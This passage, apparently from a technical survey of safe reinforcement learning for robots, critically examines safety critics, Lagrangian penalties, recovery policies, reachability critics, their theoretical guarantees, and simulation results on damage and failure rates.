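| Thananjeyan and colleagues, block lifting with a moving obstacle | 0.85 | 0.25 | 8 steps |
| Thananjeyan and colleagues, physical robot | 0.55 | 0.05 | 5 steps |

The critic flags an uncertain failure fewer steps ahead than a certain one. With SQRL's default values, a 50% chance of falling puts the critic's estimate above the threshold only if the fall is at most four steps away.

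Whether this matters depends on how early a failure becomes unavoidable. A point moving slowly through a maze can probably still turn around two steps from the wall. But the cup falls at step 41, so a perfect critic's estimate would first exceed the threshold at step 35 with SQRL's defaults, when the arm can no longer stop.

Discounting also makes the critic's value lower than the true probability of failure, so a threshold of 0.1 can allow much more than a 10% chance of failure. Suppose a walking robot has a constant 1% chance of falling at every step. The equation becomes $Q = \gamma\,(0.01 + 0.99\,Q)$, and with a discount of 0.7 its solution is about 0.02, so every action passes the filter. SQRL's simulated four-legged robot walks for up to 500 steps per episode, and at 1% per step it would fall in more than 99% of episodes. A constrained problem is attractive because the designer can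 set the tolerated risk directly, but such a discount removes much of that advantage.

A discount close to 1 has the opposite problem. At 0.99, the same walking robot gets an estimate of about 0.5 everywhere, so a threshold of 0.1 blocks everything. Thananjeyan and colleagues saw a similar effect when they plotted their critics over a map of the navigation tasks. A higher discount made the estimates rise more gradually towards obstacles, which gives earlier warning, but too high a discount spread the estimated risk across the whole map, so safe and dangerous places looked alike. Designers tune the discount and the threshold together. Srinivasan and colleagues do this in the practice environment, because tuning them on the real task would be unsafe.

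### A penalty whose weight adjusts itself

The simplest way to use the estimate in training is to subtract it from the reward, and the difficulty, as with a damage penalty, is choosing the weight. The usual answer in constrained problems is a *Lagrange multiplier*, a weight $\lambda$ that training adjusts. The policy maximises

$$\text{reward} - \lambda\,\big(Q(s,a) - \chi\big),$$

where $\chi$ is the limit on predicted risk. While the predicted risk is above the limit, $\lambda$ rises, and while it is below, $\lambda$ falls, though never below zero.

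Suppose the short way earns 0.5 more than the long way, the robot always carries on at the edge, and the risk limit is 0.1. At $\lambda = 1$ the penalty on the short way is only 0.162, so the robot takes it. The predicted risk is then 0.062 over the limit, so $\lambda$ rises. Once $\lambda$ passes $0.5/0.162$, or about 3.1, the long way becomes the better choice, the predicted risk drops to zero, and $\lambda$ falls again. Eventually $\lambda$ hovers around 3.1, and the robot takes the short way on about 62% of carries and the long way on the rest. The average risk is then $0.62 \times 0.162$, or about 0.1, which meets the limit even though each trip by the short way exceeds it. A filter with a threshold of 0.1 would never have let the robot carry on at the edge.

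Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, a method for filtering the movements of a humanoid robot, describe this adjustment as an unstable search, since the policy is updated to increase the same expression that the multiplier is updated to decrease. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that the starting value of $\lambda$ strongly affected the results. After heavy tuning, they used starting values from 10 to 5,000 for different tasks, so the designer still has to choose a penalty weight by trial and error.

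SQRL adds this penalty when it moves from the practice environment to the real task, where the penalty also trains the policy to propose actions that the filter will accept. Bharadhwaj and colleagues also use a multiplier, and they limit how much the policy may change in one update because the risk estimates come from the behaviour of the previous policy. Their proof that failures stay rare during training depends on this limit.

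### Blocking single actions

If the policy at the edge assigns a probability of 0.7 to continuing and 0.3 to retreating, SQRL's filter changes these to 0 and 1. Motor commands vary continuously, so the software can't check them all. It samples several candidates, discards those above the threshold and chooses among the rest, favouring those the policy gave a higher probability. If none passes, it takes the candidate with the lowest estimate. Srinivasan and colleagues observed that these last-resort actions usually steadied the robot but left it unable to earn much reward for the rest of the episode.

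Bharadhwaj and colleagues always take the lowest-risk candidate of their hundred, even when many would pass. This is more cautious and gives less weight to the task. Their threshold also changes during training. It is

$$\epsilon = (1-\gamma)\,(\chi - \hat V),$$

where $\hat V$ is the average number of failures per episode in the previous round. With a discount of 0.99, a limit of 3% and failures in 1% of recent episodes, the threshold is 0.0002. If the robot has recently failed in more than 3% of episodes, the threshold is negative. A true probability of failure can't be negative, so an accurate critic would let no action pass, and the robot would fall back on the least risky candidate every time. A run of accidents therefore makes the threshold very strict, which seems right. But the filter is then only as good as the critic's ranking of a hundred candidates, and the accidents are a sign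 that the ranking may be poor.

### Handing over to a recovery policy

Recovery RL trains the task policy without a safety term. When the task policy proposes an action whose estimated risk is above the threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. Thananjeyan and colleagues built the recovery policy in two ways. In the first, a network learns to output the action with the lowest estimated risk. In the second, the robot also learns a model of how its surroundings respond, uses it to predict 5 to 15 steps ahead, and picks the sequence of actions with the lowest total risk. The second version relies less on any single estimate being right.

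The handover creates a problem for the task policy, because the action it proposed is not carried out. Suppose it proposes to carry on at the edge, and the recovery policy retreats to far instead. An accurate record would list the action as a retreat, so the task policy would learn nothing about carrying on and might keep proposing it forever. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore *relabel* the record before the task policy trains on it, replacing the retreat with the proposed action and keeping far as the resulting state. The task policy is then trained as if carrying on at the edge led back to the start, and it learns to go the long way.

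The critic has to train on the record of actions performed. If it trained on the relabelled record, which lists the actions proposed, it would learn that carrying on at the edge is harmless, and the filter would start to allow it. So the algorithm keeps the two records in separate stores.

Zhang and colleagues get the same effect with a small network that corrects each action the task policy proposes. The policy trains on the rewards that follow the corrected action, but the update credits them to the proposed action.

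### Raising the estimate where data are thin

All these uses fail if the critic underrates an action that the robot has rarely tried. Bharadhwaj and colleagues address this by adding two terms to the squared error:

$$\alpha\Big(-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\;a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-\text{target}\big)^2\Big].$$

$D$ is the store of recorded steps, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the effect. Training minimizes the whole expression. The first term has a minus sign, so it pushes up the estimates for actions that the current policy would choose, while the second pushes down the estimates for actions that the robot actually took. The two terms cancel where the policy matches the recorded actions. Bharadhwaj and colleagues adapted the idea from Conservative Q-Learning, which keeps *reward* estimates low for untried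 actions, by reversing the sign.

The size of the push is easy to work out if the critic is a plain table of numbers with fixed targets. Let $\beta(a|s)$ be the share of recorded visits to $s$ in which the robot took action $a$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$Q(s,a) = \text{target} + \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\beta(a|s)} - 1\right).$$

Suppose the robot carried on in 10% of recorded visits to the edge and retreated in 90%, the current policy would do each half the time, and $\alpha$ is 0.05. The estimate for carrying on rises from 0.18 to 0.38. If the robot always takes the long way after a retreat, the estimate for retreating falls from 0 to about $-0.02$. So a conservative critic overestimates risk on average over the actions its policy would take, but it can slightly underestimate the risk of an action that is common in the records. This would be dangerous if that action were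 also risky.

For an action that never appears in the records, $\beta$ is zero and the formula has no finite value. A neural network will still output a number, which depends on how it generalises from similar actions.

The name "conservative" can obscure a more important limit. Both added terms draw their states from the store, so the loss directly raises the critic's estimates of harm for untried actions only in states the robot has visited. A robot that has carried only plastic cups will learn to be careful about untried movements with plastic cups, but that extra caution may or may not carry over to a wine glass.

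### A danger model trained on fixed labels

Lipton and colleagues avoid the Bellman equation for harm altogether. Alongside its store of dangerous states, their fear model keeps a store of safe ones, which takes in the states that come before the fear radius begins. Each training batch takes half its examples from the danger store, with label 1, and half from the safe store, with label 0. The model's output $F$ then lowers the target for the reward critic:

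$$\text{target} = r + \max_{a'} Q_{\text{reward}}(s',a') - \lambda\,F(s').$$

The weight $\lambda$ starts at zero and rises to its full value over many episodes, which Lipton and colleagues found made training more stable.

This method is simpler than a safety critic because its labels don't depend on the model's own estimates. The training targets therefore don't shift as the model learns, and a state twenty steps before the harm can be labeled without twenty rounds of updates. The permanent stores also prevent the forgetting that motivated the method, whereas a safety critic trained only on recent, filtered experience gets fewer and fewer examples of failure as the filter improves.

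The drawback is that the labels never change. A state that was dangerous under an earlier, less skilled policy stays in the danger store, even if the current policy would pass through it safely. The model also rates states rather than actions, so it penalises being at the edge of the shelf whatever the robot does there.

The half-and-half batches also distort the output. It would equal the probability of a catastrophe within the radius, as Lipton and colleagues describe it, only if danger states made up half of all experience. Suppose they make up 2%, and one visit in five to some state comes shortly before a catastrophe. In balanced batches that state would get an output of about 0.92, not 0.2. This is tolerable when the output is used as a penalty, because $\lambda$ sets the scale anyway, but it would be badly misleading if the output were used as a safety threshold. The distortion arises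 because Lipton and colleagues select examples by outcome. Recovery RL's stock of deliberate collisions doesn't cause it, because although dangerous situations are over-represented, the outcomes within each situation occur as often as they really would.

### Reachability critics

A *reachability critic* is a learned version of the Hamilton-Jacobi analysis described earlier, so it estimates the worst safety margin ahead instead of the chance of a failure. With $\ell(s)$ again as the margin, the equation is

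$$Q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s) + \gamma\,\min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big\}.$$

*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) credits this discounted form to Fisac and colleagues (2019). The original equation has no discount, so repeated updates don't reliably converge to one answer.

This update uses the best next action instead of the policy's next action, so the critic's estimate no longer depends on which policy acts afterwards. Taking the short way from far counts as safe if the robot *can* retreat from the edge, even if its current policy wouldn't. Old data therefore stay useful, and Zhang and colleagues keep a large store of past experience, including failures and near misses from earlier policies, whereas SQRL has to keep a small, fresh one. To find the best next action, they train a second network, the backup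 actor, to choose the action with the least harm. They let it control the robot in some episodes so that the critic has real data on what the backup actor does.

The two methods also treat chance differently. A critic that estimates failure probability assigns a risk of 0.2 to carrying on at the edge, and a designer may decide to accept that. Rao and colleagues count an action as safe only if it keeps the robot in recoverable states with probability 1, under every disturbance the model allows. By that standard, carrying on would be unsafe even if the cup broke only one time in five thousand.

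The discount also distorts the values here. Suppose a cup is moving toward the shelf and nothing can prevent a collision. Its margins at successive steps are 20 cm, 5 cm and $-2$ cm, and it then comes to rest 10 cm away. The true value is $-2$ at all three steps. With a discount of 0.9, the equation gives $-2$ at the collision, $-1.3$ one step before and $+0.83$ two steps before. A filter that accepts any value above zero would therefore accept the state two steps before an unavoidable collision. With a discount of 0.99, the sign is correct at all three steps. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say that a good value from their critic is a practical estimate of safety, not a certificate.

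A yes/no failure indicator, with $+1$ for safe states and $-1$ for failures, works poorly as the margin. At a discount of 0.9, a state seven steps before a certain failure already gets a positive value. And since every safe state has the same margin, a robot that stops a centimetre from the shelf learns no more than one that never went near it. Using distance as the margin makes near misses informative, which the damage measurements of Balaji and colleagues could not do. It also lets the robot compare actions when failure is unavoidable. If every action leads to contact with a person, they all have a failure probability of 1, but one may push 5 cm into the person's space and another 20 cm.

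Reachability critics usually depend on a hand-designed distance, or margin, although Nakamura and colleagues trained a classifier to supply it. Rao and colleagues list this as a limitation because continuous margins are often hard to specify outside a controlled setting. For their humanoid, Zhang and colleagues cover the robot's 31 parts with points and measure how far the deepest point has gone into a protected region around a person. Only the worst moment counts, so once the robot has pushed 5 cm into that region, a second push of 4 cm doesn't add to the measured harm. A fall doesn't count as harm unless the robot enters the region.

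## What has been proved about learning safety from failures

Several of these methods have a proof that the robot stays safe while learning. The proofs depend on assumptions about the critic, some of which are nearly as strong as the conclusion.

### SQRL's guarantee

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy the robot passes through while learning the real task keeps its discounted risk of failure below the safety threshold. They make four assumptions, which they say apply to the analysis but not to their experiments:

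- The critic is exact for every state and action in its training data.
- Those data cover every state and action the robot meets in the real task.
- An action either cannot lead straight to a failure or does so with a probability above the threshold.
- In every state that isn't a failure, some action can lead to another state that isn't a failure.

If the critic is exact for the policy in use, the core of the proof is simple averaging. The filter passes only actions whose value is below the threshold $\epsilon$, so the policy's own risk is

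$$V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,Q(s,a) < \epsilon .$$

The averaging step is easy, since an average of numbers below 0.1 is below 0.1. The hard part is getting an exact critic, which the theorem assumes. Exactness and coverage together mean that the critic is right about every action it will have to evaluate, so the theorem assumes generalisation instead of proving it. It doesn't apply to a robot that practised with plastic cups and now carries a wine glass. It also doesn't apply if the floor has become more slippery since practice, even if every state and action is familiar. Srinivasan and colleagues list queries outside the training data as a subject for further work.

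The assumption about probabilities matters because the policy keeps changing during the real task, while the published procedure keeps using the critic trained during practice. Suppose a walking robot has a 9% chance of falling at each sprinting step, and the practised policy almost always walks safely. With SQRL's default discount of 0.7, the critic gives a single sprinting step a value of about $0.7 \times 0.09 = 0.063$. This is below a threshold of 0.1, so the filter allows the step. A new policy that always sprints has a discounted risk of about 0.17, even though the filter allows every step. The assumption excludes this case, because 9% is neither zero nor above the threshold, but small risks that recur at every step are a large part of the problem in robotics. The assumption should also be stricter. A sprinting step with a 12% chance of a fall satisfies it, but the filter still allows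 the step because its discounted value is 0.084.

The last assumption is too weak to guarantee that the filter always allows at least one action. It requires only a non-zero chance of reaching another state that isn't a failure. It therefore holds in a state where even the least risky action breaks the cup nine times in ten. But with a discount of 0.7, that action has a value of at least 0.63, so the filter blocks every action. The bound also concerns discounted risk, measured from the start of the episode. A robot certain to break its cup at step 41 has a discounted risk of $0.7^{41}$, less than one in two million, so a policy that breaks every cup could meet the bound.

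### A bound that allows for error

Bharadhwaj and colleagues don't assume an exact critic. They prove that after each policy update, with high probability,

$$P(\text{failure}) \;\le\; \chi + \zeta - \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\sqrt{2\delta}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\epsilon_C.$$

The designer chooses the limit $\chi$. The sampling error $\zeta$ arises because the algorithm estimates the previous policy's failure rate from a finite number of episodes. If the true rate is 3%, the typical error with 100 episodes is 1.7 percentage points.

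The other two terms involve the *cost advantage* of an action, which is how much riskier it is than the policy's usual behaviour in the same state. $\Delta$ is the conservative critic's average overestimate of this advantage. $\epsilon_C$ is the largest magnitude, across all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage over the old one, and $\delta$ limits how far one update may move the policy.

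The last term is large because its denominator is squared. With a discount of 0.99, roughly the next 100 steps count. The new policy may act differently at any of them, and each difference may affect the 100 steps that follow, which gives a factor of 10,000. Bharadhwaj and colleagues used a discount of 0.99 and a $\delta$ of 0.01, so the term is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon_C$. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing once $\epsilon_C$ is above about 0.0007, unless the overestimation term offsets it.

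In the cup example, the limit permits only a small update. Suppose the old policy always retreats from the edge of the shelf and then takes the long way, and the new policy carries on once in a hundred visits. This is about the largest update permitted. The new policy breaks the cup on 0.2% of visits to the edge. Its $\epsilon_C$ is about 0.002, so the last term alone is about 2.8.

Only the overestimation term can cancel this. Since nobody can calculate $\epsilon_C$ before the update, Bharadhwaj and colleagues assume it is at most 2 and work out how large $\Delta$ must be to keep the failure probability within the limit. At their settings, $\Delta$ must be more than 28. But they cap the critic's output at 1, so an overestimate of 28 is impossible. Even if $\Delta$ reached 2, the limit on policy change would have to be about 200 times smaller than the one they used.

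The theorem still shows which quantities matter, but it can't explain the low failure rates in the experiments. Bharadhwaj and colleagues also tried three weights for the conservative term, from 0.05 to 5, and found nearly the same performance with each. If the guarantee were the reason for the low failure rates, a hundredfold change in the weight that controls $\Delta$ should probably have affected performance more.

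The proof also requires every action the robot takes to have passed the filter. If the critic overestimated risk enough, no action would pass, and the program would search forever. The cap of a hundred candidates prevents this, but it also lets the robot take actions that failed the filter. The paper acknowledges that the guarantee therefore fails early in training, when the critic is still inaccurate. It would also fail after a run of accidents, when the threshold turns negative.

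A companion theorem shows that the gap in task performance between the learned policy and the best policy shrinks in proportion to the number of updates, apart from an extra term that depends on the average of the multiplier $\lambda$. Bharadhwaj and colleagues argue that this term stays under control because $\lambda$ strictly decreases during training. In the earlier cup example, however, $\lambda$ settled near 3.1, so the term would not shrink to zero.

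The result on total failures is more encouraging at first sight. If the designer tightens the limit over time in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$, the number of failures in $T$ steps grows no faster than

$$\sqrt{|\mathcal S|\,|\mathcal A|\,T},$$

up to a constant, where $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. Four times as many steps then bring at most twice as many failures, so the failure rate halves. But the proof needs the same large overestimate to cancel the policy-change term, and the experiments used fixed limits. The count of states is a problem too. An arm with ten sensor readings, each rounded to ten values, has ten billion states. With ten possible commands, and leaving out the constant, the bound exceeds the number of steps taken until the robot has taken 100 billion of them.

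### A shield that depends on one critic's error

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) proves a simpler bound, which doesn't depend on how fast the policy changes. Its method gives the robot a risk budget, the expected cost it may still incur. A *backup critic* estimates the lowest future cost that any policy could achieve after each action. If the expected cost of the policy's plan exceeds the budget, a *shield* mixes in the action with the lowest backup estimate, just often enough to bring the expected cost back within the budget. For example, if carrying on at the edge has an expected cost of 0.2, retreating has an expected cost of 0 and the budget is 0.1, the robot may carry on half the time, ignoring the discount.

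For a starting budget $x_0$ that is at least the minimum the backup critic considers achievable, the expected discounted cost is at most

$$x_0 + \frac{2\Delta_b}{1-\gamma_c}.$$

Here $\gamma_c$ is the cost discount and $\Delta_b$ is the backup critic's largest error over all states and actions. With a discount of 0.99, the actual cost can exceed the budget by 200 times that error. To guarantee an actual cost of at most 0.02 with a budget of 0.01, the critic's error must be at most 0.00005 for every state and action. A designer can set a smaller budget to leave room for error, but needs to know the largest error to choose the margin.

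Test data can show the average error in the situations they contain, but not the largest error over all situations, and a single misjudged action in a state the robot has never visited is enough to make $\Delta_b$ large. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call their assumption achievable in practice and list cases in which the error shrinks to zero. One is a critic that stores its values in a table and trains with sufficient exploration, which here means trying every action in every state again and again, including the actions that break the cup. Another is a critic refitted to a growing dataset. Its error falls with the square root of the amount of data, so halving the error takes four times as much data.

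The safety bound is therefore useful during training only once the critic is accurate, which in the tabular case happens only after the dangerous exploration. As future work, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues propose adjusting the risk margin to the critic's accuracy so that even early training would be safe. They also prove that shielding preserves the best achievable reward as the critic's error goes to zero, but only in deterministic environments.

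### Why some failures are unavoidable

Bharadhwaj and colleagues accept that an agent with only a failure indicator cannot learn an accurate critic without failing. To see why, imagine two worlds that differ only at the edge of the shelf, where carrying on breaks the cup one time in five in the first world and never in the second. Until the robot carries on there, its records are identical in both worlds, with a 0 at every step, so no learning method can tell which world it is in.

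If the robot keeps taking the short way, it will eventually break a cup in the dangerous world, but if it never does, it takes a longer route in the safe world for no reason. A conservative critic makes the cautious choice more likely but cannot determine whether the caution was necessary. So to avoid every failure and still learn where the danger is, the robot needs another source of information, such as a simulator, a hand-written constraint, another robot's accidents or a person who can answer questions.

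### How many trials a rare harm takes

Harm-free experience provides evidence of safety, but very slowly. If each trial fails with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure, because a robot with a failure rate of exactly 0.1% would complete that many unharmed only 5% of the time ($0.999^n = 0.05$). If one trial fails, the tester needs about 4,700 trials in total.

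| Failure rate | Harm-free trials needed for 95% confidence that the true rate is lower | Trials needed to see 100 failures, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1,000,000 |

At one carry a minute, day and night, 3,000 carries take 50 hours and a million take nearly two years. Even 100 failures give an estimate of the overall failure rate that is accurate only to within about 20%. The critic also has to learn about every kind of accident from those same failures. If half happen at the shelf and the rest are spread evenly over twenty other places, each of those places supplies only two or three examples.

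These numbers hold only if neither the policy nor the surroundings change during the test. Strictly speaking, the count restarts after every policy update and every change in the surroundings, such as a new kind of glass. Deliberate failures, such as the collisions in Recovery RL's training data, avoid the wait for failures to happen by chance, but they include only the kinds that somebody thought to stage.

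### When the first failure is final

The proofs for SQRL and the conservative critic assume that the robot can start a new episode after a failure. That is reasonable if the failure breaks a cup, but not if it destroys the robot or kills someone. In those cases even one failure is unacceptable, so it isn't enough for total failures to grow only with the square root of the number of steps.

Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other, and so can recover from every mistake. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) drops this assumption. It studies agents that are *asymptotically optimal*, meaning that in any environment with computable probabilities, the agent's expected future reward approaches the best obtainable from its current position. This standard is weak in one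 respect, because an agent stuck in a trap meets it by doing as well as possible there.

They prove that for any event, such an agent will, with probability 1, either see the event happen or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", their term for being so restricted that it couldn't destroy itself if it tried.

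An agent guaranteed to do well in every environment has to keep trying everything. Suppose it tried something $n$ times and then stopped. In some possible environment that has behaved the same way so far, one more attempt would bring the highest possible reward forever, and the agent can't rule that environment out. If one of the things it tries has a 0.1% chance of destroying it each time, its chance of surviving 10,000 attempts is about 1 in 22,000, and that chance approaches zero as the attempts continue.

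The theorem requires that the real environment not offer near-maximal reward forever, though Cohen and colleagues say that the conclusion holds for all existing asymptotically optimal agents even without this condition. The theorem doesn't establish when the disaster will happen. It also doesn't apply to a robot whose filter permanently blocks some actions, because such a robot has no guarantee of optimality. For safety critics, the theorem is an argument against aiming for that guarantee, which means accepting that the robot may miss out on better actions.

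Giving up can be rational. In one of their examples, an agent can take a reward of 0.5 at every step or try an alternative that might give 1 at every step from some unknown time onwards. Early on, trying the alternative is worth the lost reward. After a failed try at step 100, the agent puts the chance of the better reward ever arriving at only 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent settles for 0.5.

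### Asking for help

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn from what the mentor does, the more likely it is to hand over control. They prove that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of handing over control falls to zero. The proof is for an idealised agent that weighs every computable environment, and it assumes that the mentor's true policy is among those the agent considers.

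The mentor must be trustworthy but doesn't need to be an expert. Cohen and colleagues think letting a person veto dangerous actions would be better if the person could recognise the danger in time. But they think that in complex environments a person may never carry out some dangerous sequence of actions simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and may not recognise the danger when a machine proposes it. A safety critic trained on people's judgements of proposed actions would have the same problem.

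*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does not require a prior over all environments. At each step, the agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The agent's overall score is the product of its probabilities of avoiding catastrophe at each step. Small risks lower this product much more than they would lower an average. If the probability is 99.9% at each step, the average is also 99.9%, but the chance of getting through 1,000 steps is only 37%.

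They assume what they call *local generalisation*. If $\mu(x,a)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe when taking action $a$ in situation $x$, and $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, then for any two situations $x$ and $x'$

$$\big|\mu(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu(x,\pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\|x-x'\| .$$

Reusing the mentor's action from a similar situation is almost as good as asking again. If $L$ is 0.01 per centimetre, using the movement the mentor showed for a shelf two centimetres further away changes the chance of avoiding a breakage by at most two percentage points. The agent doesn't need to know $L$. But if a movement is safe at one position and breaks the glass a millimetre further on, $L$ must be very large, and the inequality then guarantees little except for nearly identical situations.

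Plaut and colleagues prove that even with this assumption, an agent in the worst case either keeps asking the mentor for help at a steady rate forever or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. This holds even when the mentor could avoid a catastrophe with certainty.

Their positive result also requires the mentor's policy to come from a class that the agent knows and that would be simple enough to learn if mistakes were harmless. Then, as the number of steps grows, the rate at which the agent asks for help goes to zero, and so does the gap between the agent's and the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. The agent becomes about as safe as its mentor, so it won't be very safe if the mentor is careless.

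This agent learns from demonstrations of what to do rather than from damage, so no catastrophe has to happen first. It never observes the probabilities on which it is scored. Plaut and colleagues contrast it with two earlier algorithms that are guaranteed to satisfy initially unknown safety constraints without outside help. Those algorithms require the agent to start with a policy known to be strictly safe, return periodically to a starting state and observe the cost of its actions.

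## Simulation experiments on harm during and after training

The proofs don't show how often a robot with a safety critic fails in practice, and the cheapest way to measure this is in simulation. Both the number of failures during training and the failure rate of the finished policy matter. Suppose one method breaks 1,000 cups in training and none afterwards, while another breaks 50 in training and then one in every 100 it carries. The second method will have broken fewer cups in total until the robot has carried 95,000 after training, which takes more than five years at 50 a day. But if the training is done in simulation, no real cups break during it, and the first method is clearly better.

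### Failures while learning

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested their conservative critic on five simulated tasks. In two, a point or a small car has to reach a goal while avoiding traps. In two others, a robot arm pushes a block across a table and has to keep it upright in one task and inside a marked rectangle in the other. In the fifth, a four-legged robot walks as fast as it can without falling. Walking was so hard to learn that every method started from a controller that could already stand still.

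In the trap tasks, the robot has a health counter that starts at 25 and drops by one for every step it spends in a trap. The designers set the failure indicator to change to 1 only when the counter reaches zero. A robot that spends 24 steps in traps therefore has the same failure record as one that never entered a trap.

The experiments compared the conservative critic with four other methods: an algorithm that ignores safety, the same algorithm with a penalty of 10 per failure, CPO, and a method that trains several safety critics and uses their disagreement to measure uncertainty. Each method was trained four times with different random seeds, and the risk limit was 3%. The conservative critic reduced failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods, and its task rewards were similar or better. Most of the other results appear only as curves.

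CPO and the method with several critics also got close to zero failures by the end, so the final policies differed little in safety. The conservative critic's advantage was reaching that level much sooner. The comparison with CPO may be a little unfair, since CPO is designed for a cost that varies continuously and the cost in these tasks is only a yes or no. The method with several critics is a better comparison for testing conservative training because it also has a safety critic. Its slower progress suggests that the conservative term helps, but this is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that a hundredfold change in the term's weight barely affected performance. Perhaps a small weight is enough, or some other difference between the two methods explains the slower progress.

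Stricter limits led to fewer failures and slower learning. Even with the limit at zero, the robots failed quite a few times early on, when the critic was still inaccurate. The average failure rate fell to the chosen limit after about 500 episodes. A robot that failed in a fifth of those episodes would have failed 100 times by then, so the limit is a target for the failure rate and doesn't cap the total harm during training.

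Thananjeyan and colleagues shorten this early period by supplying recorded failures beforehand. They tested Recovery RL in six simulated domains. In three, the agent moves a point among obstacles and observes only the point's position. In a fourth, it moves a point through a short maze and observes images of the maze. In the other two, a robot arm must lift a red block from among others without toppling any, and in one of these a second arm moves in and out of its way. A violation ends the episode. They trained each method ten times in each domain.

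Their measure combines success and harm in one number, which they update after every episode:

$$\frac{1+\text{task successes so far}}{1+\text{violations so far}} .$$

Recovery RL compares methods by the ratio of task successes to constraint violations, adding one to each count to avoid division by zero. Its ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. The other methods usually completed the task about as often, but with many more violations.

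A ratio like this is easy to misread. If the number of successes stays the same, a twentyfold gain could mean a drop from 19 violations to none or from 1,999 to 99. A robot with 10 successes and no violations scores 11, while one with 100 successes and 10 violations scores about 9, even though many users would prefer the second. The count also starts with the first episode of the task, so it mixes accidents from early learning with the behaviour of the finished policy.

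The measure also leaves out the recorded failures, which for block lifting included 363 toppled blocks. If Recovery RL topples 9 blocks while learning the task and another method topples 199, with equal successes, the measure gives Recovery RL a twentyfold lead. Counting the 363 recorded blocks against both methods shrinks that lead to about 1.5-fold. In practice the recordings could involve far fewer toppled blocks, because Thananjeyan and colleagues found that 1,000 recorded steps worked well in place of the usual 20,000. At the same rate of toppling, 1,000 steps would contain about 18 toppled blocks, and the lead in this example would be nearly eightfold.

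The robot seems to learn about danger mostly from the recordings of staged failures. Removing them made performance in block lifting much worse, while freezing the critic and the recovery policy once the task began reduced it less. This is encouraging for anyone who can stage failures under supervision, but it also makes it more serious to leave out a kind of failure.

In most domains, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred. So the critic had usually detected the danger, but either it did so too late or the recovery policy wasn't good enough to prevent the violation. Late detection fits the low safety discounts that Thananjeyan and colleagues used, which give only a few steps' warning. A weak recovery policy fits their block-lifting results, where the recovery policy that plans ahead did much better than the one that outputs the action with the lowest estimated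 risk. They suspect that planning compensates for errors in the critic.

Neither group tested the other's method, so these experiments can't show whether conservative training or staged failures prevents more harm.

### Damage done by finished policies

Balaji and colleagues mainly study what a policy breaks after training. They train with PPO, a common algorithm that improves a policy in small updates, and use a damage penalty instead of a safety critic. The penalty is the health lost by all objects, multiplied by a weight. A run counts as a safe completion if the robot finishes the task and every object still has more than 95 of its 100 health points.

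| Task | Starting point | Safe completion without the penalty | Safe completion with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelving a cereal box | Policy copied from human demonstrations | 13% | 33% |
| Moving a cup of water | Policy copied from human demonstrations | 20% | 100% |
| Placing a plate | No earlier training | Almost 0% | Over 80% |

The shelving result is the weakest of the three. The copied policy turns random numbers into arm movements, and training changed only the choice of those numbers, which probably limited how much safer the robot could become. Balaji and colleagues also started from their least safe policy, which left plenty of room for improvement. If each rate comes from 30 runs, as in their tests of copied policies, the difference is between 4 and 10 safe runs, which chance could plausibly explain.

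The cup policy had learned from 25 safe and 25 unsafe demonstrations. It always got the cup to its goal, but only a fifth of its runs were safe. After another 30,000 steps of training with the penalty, every run was safe. The robot received a reward of 300 for success and lost 1 for each health point an object lost, with a large extra penalty if any object's health reached zero. It could therefore have spilled on a laptop, taking 60 points off its health, and still kept most of the reward for success. Since the robot stopped damaging things anyway, it could probably move the cup safely with almost no loss in task performance. A penalty should work well in such cases, because its exact weight hardly matters.

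The plate policy learned from scratch in 100,000 steps. With a damage weight of 2, it learned to put the plate down gently instead of dropping it. Balaji and colleagues plot the damage falling during training, but they set no limit on it because a simulated plate costs nothing to replace.

Researchers can use the same damage signal to test policies that someone else trained. Balaji and colleagues ran NVIDIA's GR00T, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, without training it further on their tasks. In this test, they counted a run as unsafe if any damage occurred.

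| Task | Completed | Completed without damage | Average health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave door | 92% | 4% | 34 |
| Turn on a microwave | 92% | 12% | 41 |
| Open a single door | 92% | 32% | 51 |
| Ignite wood | 60% | 0% | 8 |
| Move an item from counter to microwave | 20% | 20% | 29 |

An ordinary benchmark would record only the first column of results and rate the model as very good at opening microwave doors. Part of the gap comes from the strict definition of safety, which counts a run with a single scratch as unsafe. But an average health of 34 means the damage was usually far worse than a scratch, at least by the thresholds Balaji and colleagues chose. The damaged object may also be the robot, since the software tracks its health too.

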